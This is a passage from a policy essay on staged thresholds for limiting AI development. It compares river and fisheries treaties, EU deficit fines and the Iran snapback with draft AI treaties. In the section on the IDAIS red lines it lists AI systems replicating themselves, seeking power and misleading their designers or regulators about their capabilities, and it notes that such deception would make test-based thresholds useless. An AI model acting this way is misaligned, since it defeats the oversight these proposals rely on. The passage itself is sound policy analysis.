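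Published thresholds would also help, because a company could show that it had not crossed one. Amodei's plan offers only some of this protection. Its thresholds would be set in advance, but officials could also block any "unacceptable" risk, which would leave them almost as much freedom as they had in June. A law could reserve that power for unforeseen emergencies, and require officials to publish their reasons and lift the block after a fixed time unless they renewed it.

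### Agreements among competitors

OpenAI's common limits face a legal obstacle even if every developer wants them. US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to build better models could count as one. A safety motive may not justify it, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for a professional society's ban on competitive bidding.

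Agreements on how to test models or report incidents carry less legal risk because they leave companies free to compete on products. A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed training, also avoids the problem, but its rivals need not follow. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The White House Accord has no legal force, so it is unlikely to protect an agreement to limit development. OpenAI and its competitors would probably need legislation to make common limits binding, by permitting the agreement or imposing the limits directly.

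## Shared rivers and fish stocks: treaties that escalate before harm occurs

A US law on AI development would leave developers in other countries free to continue, so a common limit would eventually need an agreement between states. Treaties on shared rivers and fish stocks already impose duties before anyone suffers harm. A state that plans a risky project on a shared river must notify its neighbours, wait for their reply and discuss their objections. States that fish the same stock must act as it approaches a danger level. Both kinds of treaty leave important decisions to the states they bind, and both have been tested in difficult disputes, over two pulp mills on the River Uruguay and over mackerel in the north-east Atlantic.

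### Notice, reply and standstill

The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), in force since August 2014, applies to rivers, lakes and connected groundwater that lie in more than one state. Articles 11 to 19 cover projects that "may have a significant adverse effect" on the other states that share the water. That phrase serves as the warning threshold, and the convention does not define it with a number.

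Before a state starts such a project or lets a company start one, it must notify the other states and send them the available technical data, including any environmental impact assessment. The other states have six months to study the plan and reply. A state that finds the evaluation especially difficult can get six more months. During this time, the planning state must answer requests for further data and may not begin without the others' consent.

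If no state replies, the project can go ahead, but the planning state must still use the river equitably and take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm. A state that missed the deadline may recover less compensation, because the planning state can deduct the cost of work it would not have done if that state had objected in time. A state that objects must document its reasons. The two sides then consult and, if necessary, negotiate in good faith. The objecting state can demand another six-month standstill, but only when it sends its objection.

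Suppose that an upstream state plans a dam and its downstream neighbour uses all the time available.

| Month | Step | May the upstream state build? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It notifies its neighbour and sends the data | Only with the neighbour's consent |
| 6 | The neighbour, having asked for more time, is still studying the plan | Only with the neighbour's consent |
| 12 | The neighbour objects, gives reasons and requests a further standstill | No |
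| 12 to 18 | The two states consult and negotiate | No, unless they agree otherwise |
| 18 | The standstill ends, with or without agreement | Yes, subject to its duties on fair use and harm |

If the neighbour had objected at month 6 without asking for an extension, the wait would have ended at month 12.

The planning state is the first to judge whether its project might cause significant harm. If it doesn't notify a neighbour that has reasonable grounds for concern, the neighbour can request a notification. The planning state must then provide one or explain in writing why it need not. A neighbour that isn't satisfied with the explanation can insist on talks and on a six-month pause in the project while they take place. A state can't avoid this procedure just by denying the risk, as long as its neighbour knows about the plan. Dams are hard to hide, but a government might not learn that a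 foreign company is training a dangerous model until the training is over.

A state can also skip the standstill when a project is of the "utmost urgency" for public health, public safety or other equally important interests. The state makes the formal declaration of urgency itself, though it must also send the data and consult if asked. In an AI treaty, a government that feared falling behind a rival could try to use such an exception for almost any military model. The waiting periods would also have to be much shorter, since an AI developer can release several new models in 18 months.

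### What the pulp mills cost Uruguay

The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) concerned a similar procedure in a 1975 treaty between the two countries. The treaty gives a joint river commission 30 days to decide whether a project might cause the other country significant damage. If the commission decides that it might, or cannot agree, the country planning the project must notify its neighbour. A deadlock therefore leads to more scrutiny, a little like the voting rules under which an escalation takes effect unless a majority stops it. The neighbour has 180 days to respond, and if it objects, the two countries have another 180 days to reach agreement.

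Uruguay approved two mills on its bank of the river, one planned by the Spanish company ENCE and the other by the Finnish company Botnia. It issued the first environmental permits in October 2003 and February 2005 without giving the commission the information it had repeatedly requested. Uruguay argued that the companies had told the commission about their plans. The Court replied that the duty to inform lay with the state and that information from companies could not replace it. On that reasoning, a developer's published safety report would not fulfill its government's duty to notify other governments.

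In May 2005 Argentina and Uruguay set up a group of experts to resolve the dispute within 180 days. While the group was working, Uruguay authorised a port, a chimney and the concrete foundations of the Botnia mill. Uruguay argued that preparatory work was allowed, but the Court treated it as part of the construction. The Court held that a state may neither build nor authorise building while the procedure is running, because otherwise the talks would have no purpose.

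The talks failed in early February 2006. Argentina argued that Uruguay then had to wait for the Court's judgment. The Court disagreed, holding that once the negotiating period is over, the planning state may "proceed with construction at its own risk". The treaty empowered the Court to settle disputes about the treaty's meaning, but not to decide whether a mill should be built. The judgment covers only the 1975 treaty, but the standstill in the UN convention also expires, and neither text gives the neighbour a veto.

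Argentina asked the Court to order the Botnia mill dismantled, award compensation and require guarantees that Uruguay would follow the procedure in future. The Court granted only a declaration. It found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate, and that declaring the breach was sufficient satisfaction. It refused to order the mill's removal because Uruguay had been free to build after February 2006 and Argentina had not proved that the mill harmed the river. It also rejected Argentina's argument that Uruguay had to prove the mill harmless, holding that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

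Work on the mill also continued during the case. Argentina asked for an interim order suspending construction, but the Court refused in July 2006. The mill opened in November 2007, and the judgment came in April 2010. The dispute did hurt Uruguay in other ways. According to the Court's overview of the case, Uruguay complained that Argentine protesters had blockaded an important bridge between the countries from November 2006, at considerable cost to its economy.

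Following the procedure might have delayed Uruguay by only about three weeks. Botnia completed its permit application on 7 April 2004. If Uruguay had sent the commission complete documents that day, and everyone had used all the time the treaty normally allows, the procedure would have ended 390 days later, at the start of May 2005. Uruguay authorised the first groundworks on 12 April 2005. The delay could have been longer, because the commission could extend the first 180 days for a complex project, and incomplete documents would have postponed the start.

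The Court's remedy was reasonable, because tearing down a working factory that had caused no proven harm would have been out of proportion to a breach of procedure. The judgment also had value beyond the dispute. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes it as recognising environmental impact assessment as a duty under international law. But under this remedy, a state that is confident its project is harmless, or that nobody can prove otherwise, has little legal reason to wait. The problem would be worse with AI, because by the time a court ruled four years later, nobody could recall a model whose weights anyone can download. An AI treaty would need to penalise breaking the standstill even without proof of harm.

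### Limits and targets for fish stocks

The danger to a fish stock comes from many boats over many years, so a procedure for single projects would do little. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers stocks that straddle national and international waters and species that migrate over long distances, such as tuna. Article 6 and Annex II (Centre for International Law, *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*) require states to set two kinds of reference point for each stock. A limit reference point marks the boundary of safe fishing, and a target reference point marks the level managers aim for. Either can be a stock size or a rate of fishing.

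States must also decide in advance what they will do if the stock passes a reference point. When the stock approaches one, they must take measures to prevent this, and if it happens anyway, they must carry out the agreed action without delay. They may not postpone measures because scientific information is lacking. Under Annex II, the risk of passing a limit must be very low.

The duty to act therefore begins before the limit, but the agreement does not specify how close counts as approaching. States also choose the reference points and the action themselves, usually through regional organisations. Many of these organisations take scientific advice from bodies such as the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which has developed a more exact rule.

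### A rule that tightens gradually

ICES uses a lower limit for the size of a fish stock and, above it, a trigger level at which fishing should start to fall. *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), ICES's advice for 2026, puts the limit at 3.07 million tonnes of spawning fish, the smallest stock that has produced plenty of young in the past, and the trigger at 4.12 million tonnes.

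ICES sets the trigger by multiplying the limit by e^(1.65 × 0.179), or about 1.34, where 0.179 measures the uncertainty of its stock estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a stock estimated to be exactly at the trigger has only about a 5 percent chance of being below the limit. This is a clear way to set a margin, and AI regulators could copy it if they knew how large their tests' errors typically are, but at present they mostly don't know.

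Above the trigger, the permitted fishing rate for mackerel is 0.191, which would remove about 17 percent of the adult fish in a year if nothing else killed any. Below the trigger, the rate falls in proportion to the stock:

permitted rate = 0.191 × (estimated stock ÷ trigger level)

ICES estimated the stock at 2.74 million tonnes in 2025, about 67 percent of the trigger, so the rule gives a rate of 0.127. That corresponds to a catch of 299,010 tonnes in 2026, compared with 435,390 tonnes at the full rate.

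A stepped rule would treat the same stock differently. The invented one in this table cuts the rate to 0.140 when the stock falls below the trigger and to 0.070 when it falls below the limit.

| Estimated stock (million tonnes) | Rate under the sliding rule | Rate under the stepped rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 4.10 | 0.190 | 0.140 |
| 3.60 | 0.167 | 0.140 |
| 3.10 | 0.144 | 0.140 |
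| 3.00 | 0.139 | 0.070 |
| 2.74 | 0.127 | 0.070 |

When the estimate falls from 4.13 to 4.10 million tonnes, the stepped rule cuts the permitted rate by more than a quarter, although no survey could reliably distinguish stocks of those two sizes. The sliding rule cuts the rate by less than 1 percent, so fishing states have much less to gain from disputing a small difference in the estimate. It also avoids the stepped rule's long intervals between thresholds, in which a shrinking stock triggers no further duty.

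But a sliding rule needs a duty that can vary by degree, as a catch limit does. A developer's duty to notify an authority can't, but hours of testing, the number of customers with access and the length of a waiting period could. The rule also needs a measure on which equal changes mean roughly the same thing. A stock of two million tonnes is half a stock of four million, but a model that scores 60 on a test of hacking skill is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30. Where the measure is that crude, a few steps are better than a smooth curve, which would imply more precision than the measure has.

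Once a stock is below its limit, ICES applies a stricter calculation than the slope alone. For mackerel, it calculated that a catch of 174,357 tonnes would give the stock an even chance of being back above the limit in 2027. ICES had recently updated its guidelines for such stocks. PelAC (2026), a council of fishing companies and other interest groups that advises the EU, complained that two ICES groups had made conflicting recommendations for mackerel as a result.

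By then even drastic cuts could not guarantee a quick recovery. ICES estimated a 57 percent chance that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027 under the sliding rule, 50 percent under its own advice and 39 percent with no fishing.

The gradual part of the rule had no chance to take effect for mackerel. In ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024), the stock was still above the trigger. A year later it was below the limit, partly because it had shrunk and partly because ICES had revised its methods and reference points. Many failing US banks likewise skipped the middle categories of the capital rule. Whether a rule tightens gradually or in steps, it doesn't give much warning if the measurement jumps, as it might when a developer finds a better way to test a model.

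### Mackerel and the division of the catch

ICES advises on catches, but governments set the quotas. Coastal states in the north-east Atlantic repeatedly agreed to keep their total catches of mackerel and similar fish within the advised limits but could not agree on national shares, according to Fishnews' *Лимиты путассу и сельди в Атлантике пока не поделили*. Each state then set its own quota, and together the quotas far exceeded the agreed total.

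| Year | Catch advised by ICES (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Actual catch | Excess over advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770,358 | 864,000 | 838,441 | 9% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |

ICES puts the average excess since 2010 at 39 percent.

The states cannot agree on shares partly because the fish move. Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and more than 112,000 tonnes in 2008, so shares based on earlier catches would have left it almost nothing. A state that accepts a smaller share also cannot be sure that the others won't catch the fish it gives up. Britain, Norway and the Faroe Islands reached a sharing deal in 2024, but the EU did not join it.

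In July 2025 PelAC (2025) warned that the stock would probably fall below its limit if quotas stayed above the advice, and accused other parties of acting contrary to the 1995 agreement. Two months later ICES reported that the stock was already below the limit. Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди* reports that catches of mackerel, herring and blue whiting exceeded the advice by about 7.5 million tonnes over a decade, and that all the fisheries for these stocks have lost their Marine Stewardship Council sustainability certificates.

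For 2026, even the agreement on the total broke down. WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports that most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which manages fishing in the region's international waters, rejected the EU's call to follow the advice on mackerel. Russia then claimed 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5 percent of the total allowable catch, according to a European Commission statement in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Those figures imply a total of about 300,000 tonnes, which is 72 percent above the advice. The sliding rule would have allowed almost exactly the same total, which suggests that governments picked the more lenient of the two calculations ICES had published.

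In June 2026 the other NEAFC members limited Russia to 1,495 tonnes in international waters and agreed not to refuel or take fish from Russian vessels that exceed the limit. The EU, Britain and Iceland also closed their ports to vessels carrying more than the limit. The measures were due to take effect in August despite Russia's objection. So states can penalize a state that ignores a shared limit without a court or that state's consent. But Russia was not the only cause of the overfishing. In 2024 the total catch exceeded the advised amount by about 158,000 tonnes, and Russia caught 84,526 tonnes, so the other states would have exceeded the advised total even without Russia's catch.

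The advice for 2027 is 352,938 tonnes, double that for 2026, and the stock is back above its critical threshold, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*. This is only weak evidence that the cuts worked, because ICES had warned that its forecast for 2027 depended heavily on assumptions about young fish it had not yet counted. At NEAFC's latest annual session, a majority of members adopted the new figure as the total catch limit, with Russia voting against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

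Governments leave the measurements and calculations to ICES, but they still set the total catch limit, divide it among themselves and police their own fleets. The measurements also depend partly on governments, because ICES uses the catches they report, and it suspects that they underreported considerably before 2000. NEAFC can do little about most of the fishing, since only 14 percent of the 2024 catch came from the waters it regulates.

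Duties that apply to each AI model separately would avoid the dispute over shares, because a state that has its developers' models tested takes nothing from other states. A cap on the total computing power used for training would still be open to that dispute, since governments could all accept the cap and yet claim shares that add up to more than it allows.

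## EU deficit fines and Iran sanctions: escalation unless a vote stops it

Governments can agree on a limit and how to measure it, and still do nothing when one of them crosses it. This is most likely when the next step requires a vote, because each government may want the offender's support on other matters or expect to need the same leniency later. EU finance ministers let their deficit procedure stall this way in 2003. The EU later adopted a reverse vote, under which a penalty takes effect unless a stated majority rejects it, and the UN Security Council included a similar rule in its 2015 resolution on Iran.

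### The steps of the deficit procedure

EU countries are expected to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP, and their debt below 60 percent of GDP or falling towards it fast enough. If a country breaches these limits, the European Commission can start the excessive deficit procedure. The member states' finance ministers, meeting as the Council of the EU, make the main decisions. The deadlines below come from *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), in the version in force since April 2024.

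| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the breach | Commission | None stated |
| Finding that the deficit is excessive, with recommendations | Council | Normally four months from the date for reporting budget data |
| Corrective action and a public report on it | The country's government | Up to six months, or three in serious cases |
| Finding that the country has not taken effective action | Council | Immediately after that deadline |
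| Notice to take specific measures (euro countries only) | Council | Two months |
| Sanctions (euro countries only) | Council | Four months after the notice |

The Council acts on the Commission's recommendation and needs a qualified majority, which is well over half, and the country concerned has no vote. The procedure pauses while the country complies.

### France and Germany in 2003

The Council found an excessive deficit in Germany in January 2003 and in France that June. France had until 3 October to act. On 8 October the Commission asked the Council to find that France had taken no effective action, and in November it asked for a similar finding on Germany. It also recommended giving both countries notice to end their excessive deficits by 2005. France would have had to cut its deficit by 1 percent of GDP in 2004, after adjusting for the economic cycle, and Germany by 0.8 percent, according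 to the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004).

These demands were fairly lenient. The Council had originally given France until 2004, and the European Central Bank thought the Commission had already stretched the rules to their limit (*Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, 2003).

The recommendations needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, and on 25 November none of them passed. Only euro countries could vote on giving notice, and no country could vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. The ministers instead adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold as long as the two governments kept their promises to bring their deficits below 3 percent by 2005. RFE/RL reported at the time that, among the euro countries, only the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Spain voted against the conclusions.

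The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled partly for each side. According to its press summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the Court annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council had suspended the procedure on grounds that its own regulation did not allow, and had changed its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But the Court would not review the failed votes, because when a recommendation does not get the required majority, the Council has made no decision that a court could annul.

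The Council therefore had to follow the rules when it acted, but it could still halt the procedure by not acting. King (2004) concluded in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that the ruling appeared to leave the Council free to ignore the Commission's recommendations. In 1997, EU leaders had invited the Council to always explain in writing why it did not act on a recommendation and to publish how each country voted. That invitation was much weaker than the rule for US bank supervisors, whose written decision to keep a failing bank open expires after at most 90 days.

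### The reverse vote

In 2011, after the euro area's debt crisis had begun, the EU made penalties harder to block. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) applies only to euro countries. Once the Council finds that a country has not taken effective action on its deficit, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of the country's GDP. The fine counts as adopted unless the Council rejects it by a qualified majority within 10 days.

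Only the other euro countries vote, and a rejection needs at least 72 percent of them, representing at least 65 percent of their combined population. Suppose 20 countries can vote on a fine, and eight support it, seven oppose it and five abstain. An ordinary qualified majority would require at least 11 votes in favour, so the fine would fail. Under the reverse vote, the opponents would need 15 votes to stop it, so the fine would stand.

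The regulation also created two milder penalties that use the same voting rule. A country that strays too far from its budget targets may first have to deposit 0.2 percent of GDP with the Commission, which pays interest on it. If the Council then finds an excessive deficit, the deposit stops earning interest. If the country still does not act, the deposit becomes the fine. The sum stays at 0.2 percent throughout, but the country first loses the use of the money, then the interest, and finally the money itself. An AI agreement could copy this design by requiring developers or states to make a deposit when they cross an early warning threshold.

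The reverse vote covers the penalties but not the finding that triggers them. Ministers must still decide, by an ordinary qualified majority, that a country has failed to act, and this is one of the votes that failed in 2003. The new rule would therefore not have led to fines for France and Germany.

### The cancelled fines of 2016

On 12 July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action and would miss their deadlines for getting their deficits below 3 percent of GDP, according to the Council of the EU's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council* (2016). This finding legally obliged the Commission to propose fines. Transparency International EU notes that sanctions had not been possible before under the strengthened rules.

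However, the regulation allows the Commission to recommend a smaller fine, or none, in exceptional economic circumstances or if the country makes a reasoned request. Portugal made such a request on 18 July, citing its past budget cuts and reforms, its promises for 2016 and 2017, and the uncertainty after Britain's vote to leave the EU.

In *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), the Council of the EU put the standard fine for Portugal at €358.7 million. It found no exceptional economic circumstances. Portugal claimed that a fine would make the deficit harder to correct, but the Council replied that the amount was small enough to be compatible with correcting it. The Council still cancelled the fine, mainly because of Portugal's earlier cuts and its new commitments.

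The Commission had recommended cancelling both fines on 27 July (European Commission, *Stability and Growth Pact*, 2016). Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, said a rigid approach would have been "counterproductive and punitive", according to EU Reporter. Under the reverse vote, the proposal passed automatically when the 10 days ended without a qualified majority against it, The Portugal News reported. The rule existed to make fines easier to impose, but in this case governments that wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to get one.

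The Commission may have been right to be lenient. Portugal's government expected a deficit of 2.2 percent that year, below the 2.5 percent the Council required. The Council also set new deadlines and gave both countries formal notice, a step it had failed to take in 2003. But the countries avoided a penalty for breaking earlier commitments by promising to do better. Reversing the voting rule had moved discretion from the ministers to the Commission, which could use it before any vote took place.

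### Smaller fines since 2024

The 2024 reform made part of the first step automatic. The Commission must now report on a country if its debt is above 60 percent of GDP, its budget is not close to balance, and it has departed from its agreed spending path by more than 0.3 percent of GDP in a year or 0.6 percent in total. The Commission and the Council then weigh other factors, including increased defence investment, before deciding whether the deficit is excessive.

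The reform also changed the fine at the last step of the procedure to at most 0.05 percent of GDP for every six months until the country takes effective action. For an economy the size of Portugal's in 2015, that would be up to €90 million every six months. Smaller, repeated fines may be easier for governments to accept, and they give the country a reason to act quickly. The reform did not change the separate 0.2 percent fine in the 2011 regulation, but Agence Europe's *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council* reports a later deal to amend that regulation.

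Bulgaria may be the next test. The Council opened a procedure after forecasts put the country's 2026 deficit at 4.1 percent of GDP, and gave it until 15 October to act (The Brussels Times, *EU launches deficit crackdown on Bulgaria over forecast breaches through 2027*). In November the Commission proposed escalating the procedures against both Bulgaria and Hungary (Budapest Business Journal, *EU Commission Proposes Escalating Hungary’s Excessive Deficit Procedure*, 2026). Bulgaria uses the euro, so a finding that it has not taken effective action would trigger a fine. The fine would be up to 0.02 percent of GDP (BNT, *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance*), a tenth of the share Portugal faced. The finance ministers are due to decide on 11 December 2026.

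### Why a veto could not save Iran's sanctions relief

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. In return, the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. It endorsed the agreement unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). But if Iran later broke its promises, Russia or China could veto any new sanctions, since both are permanent members of the Council.

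Resolution 2231 avoided this problem with a procedure called snapback. Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Security Council, describes two stages. A participant in the deal could first take its complaint to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. If that failed, the participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", which started a 30-day period.

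During those 30 days, the Security Council had to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member put one forward within 10 days, the council's president had to do so. Unless the resolution passed, the provisions of seven earlier resolutions would apply again, according to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025). A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. Russia could therefore veto new sanctions but could not block the return of the earlier ones, which required no resolution. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the continued relief.

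The notifying state had to believe that Iran was in significant breach, but it did not have to prove this to the Security Council. The procedure could only restore all the restrictions together, so it could not restore one as a warning. As with EU fines, the sanctions took effect unless a vote stopped them, but the procedure had none of the smaller steps that come before an EU fine.

### The 2020 attempt and the return of sanctions in 2025

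The United States tried to use snapback on 20 August 2020, two years after it left the deal, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on The United States’ Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020) recounts. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that the resolution named it as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not remove a right the resolution gave it. Most members of the Security Council disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. An AI agreement with a similar rule would need to specify whether a state that withdraws can still start the process.

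Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October, so a notice sent after 18 September would have left less than 30 days. On 26 September the Security Council rejected a proposal by Russia and China to extend the resolution to 18 April 2026 and allow more time for talks, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned the next evening, 27 September, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* dates their return to 28 September, probably because it was already past midnight in Europe.

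Russia had argued beforehand that the three European states had broken their obligations under the deal and so could not use its procedures. China objected that snapback would undermine diplomacy. The Europeans replied that they had met the conditions, as a report by the United Nations (2025) sets out. Iran maintains that the resolution expired in October with all its provisions. Iran's Mission to the UN adds that UN staff have no authority to declare the old sanctions back in force.

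Russia's objection has some merit, since a state that has broken an agreement has a weaker claim to enforce it. But the resolution's wording favours the Europeans. They were still participants, they gave notice before the resolution expired, and the Security Council did not vote to continue the relief. If a dispute over validity could suspend the process, any state that opposed the sanctions could block them by raising one, despite the 30-day limit.

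Governments split over compliance along much the same lines. The EU reimposed its own sanctions within days, while Russia and China did not accept that the UN measures were back. UN sanctions depend on each government to enforce them at its ports, banks and borders, so the refusal of two permanent Security Council members leaves a large gap in enforcement. The economic effect is hard to isolate because separate US sanctions had already discouraged much trade with Iran.

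### Who can start, who can stop and who can refuse

| | EU deficit fine | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The Commission, after the Council finds that a country has not taken effective action | Any state still participating in the deal |
| Basis for starting | Published budget data and an assessment of the country's measures | The notifying state's belief that there is a significant breach |
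| If nobody votes to stop it | The Commission's recommendation takes effect after 10 days | All the earlier sanctions return after 30 days |
| Who can stop it | A qualified majority of the other euro countries, or the Commission by recommending no fine | Nine members of the Security Council, if no permanent member uses its veto |

Snapback is much harder to stop once it begins, but also easier to misuse. A government could start it for reasons unrelated to the breach, and a permanent member that did so could also ensure it succeeded. In an AI agreement, a state could use such a power to halt a rival's leading model on weak evidence. The Commission is more neutral because it is not one of the competing governments, but it still has to work with them, and in 2016 it chose not to press for a penalty.

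Powerful states can defeat either procedure. In 2003, France and Germany had enough support to stop the deficit procedure before it imposed a duty on them. In 2025, Russia and China could not block the return of UN sanctions on Iran, so they rejected the duty to apply them. A reverse vote can prevent a powerful state from blocking a decision, but it cannot make that state carry the decision out. If an AI agreement ordered a hold on an American or Chinese model, that country's government could refuse to enforce it, and the other parties would need measures they could apply without its help.

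## Draft international AI agreements with steps below the limit

Two draft AI treaties from 2025 would impose duties before development must stop. One would rely on each government to pause its own developers. The other would let American and Chinese inspectors refuse permission for a training run before it begins. No government has adopted either draft, and the steps governments have taken recently are more modest. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, and Britain has proposed a G20 compact that sets no thresholds.

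### The Beijing red lines and the Venice thresholds

Both drafts followed work by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior scientists and governance experts. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing, predates the *Global Call* by eighteen months. Under its five red lines, no AI system should:

- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have explicitly approved this and are helping
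- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

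The last red line protects the evidence for the other four, since a system that can reliably deceive its testers makes any test-based threshold useless. The red line on cyberattacks concerns what a system can do, so safeguards don't help a developer comply with it. Read literally, it may already forbid GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for its ability to attack well-protected systems without human help.

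The Beijing statement proposes few measures below these lines. Governments would register models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds", but the statement gives no figures. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, and countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules inadequate.

Participants at a September 2024 meeting in Venice, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, discussed enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels "indicating that a model may cross or come close to crossing a red line". A model below these thresholds would need only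 limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a high-confidence safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States "could require that independent experts approve" this case before further training or deployment.

This is a warning threshold followed by a hold and, optionally, a pause. The statement also suggests one automatic check that safely shuts a model down if someone operates it outside the conditions its safety case assumed. But it does not set threshold levels or name a body to declare them crossed. It also acknowledges that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model. If developers cannot yet produce a convincing quantitative case, strict enforcement would hold every model above the threshold indefinitely.

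A few months earlier, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU had agreed to develop shared thresholds, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Two years later, no authoritative and universally accepted set existed.

### A treaty that relies on safety institutes

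Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* before writing their own. Most regulate models above a training compute threshold, which ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations across the proposals. Some rely mainly on a single limit. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning the development of any system above an agreed amount of compute. Others add a step below the ban. Tolga Bilge's draft would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 operations and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10^25.

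The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend has one compute threshold and no fixed ban. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise this threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and risk management. The institutes could also demand a safety case. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would not exempt an international laboratory.

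If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". The paper's summary says the institutes can pause development themselves, but the detailed provisions only let them make the finding and leave enforcement to governments. The most intrusive tests need security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other institutes would then have to accept its results. An American institute would probably judge American models, and the US government would decide whether to enforce the judgement.

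The draft is also unclear about doubtful cases. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause begins only if they determine that it does. An institute could easily be unsure either way, as Anthropic was about Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

The proposals in the review differ on who should bear the burden of proof in such a case. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers provide positive evidence of safety, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Righetti's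 trials are slow, so a pause could come too late, while requiring proof of safety could stop harmless models. The drafters of a treaty with a duty to pause have to choose which of these errors to risk, and the conditional draft's wording is compatible with either approach.

### A monitored band below a ban

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, and the draft aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities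 before training it, so they limit compute instead.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 are monitored. A state must report each of these runs before it starts, including all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China must be at the site and "must provide written approval before training may commence". Either can refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only training methods on an approved list.

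During the training run, an international technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model. If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can pause that run or a class of runs until it considers them safe. It can also test the finished model, mainly to see whether the thresholds need to change.

| | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute figures | One threshold, which the institutes would set | Monitoring above 10^22 operations. Ban above 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training |
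| Duties below the limit | Tests during development, security and governance audits, possibly a safety case | Report before training, written approval, approved methods, monitoring, possibly tests |
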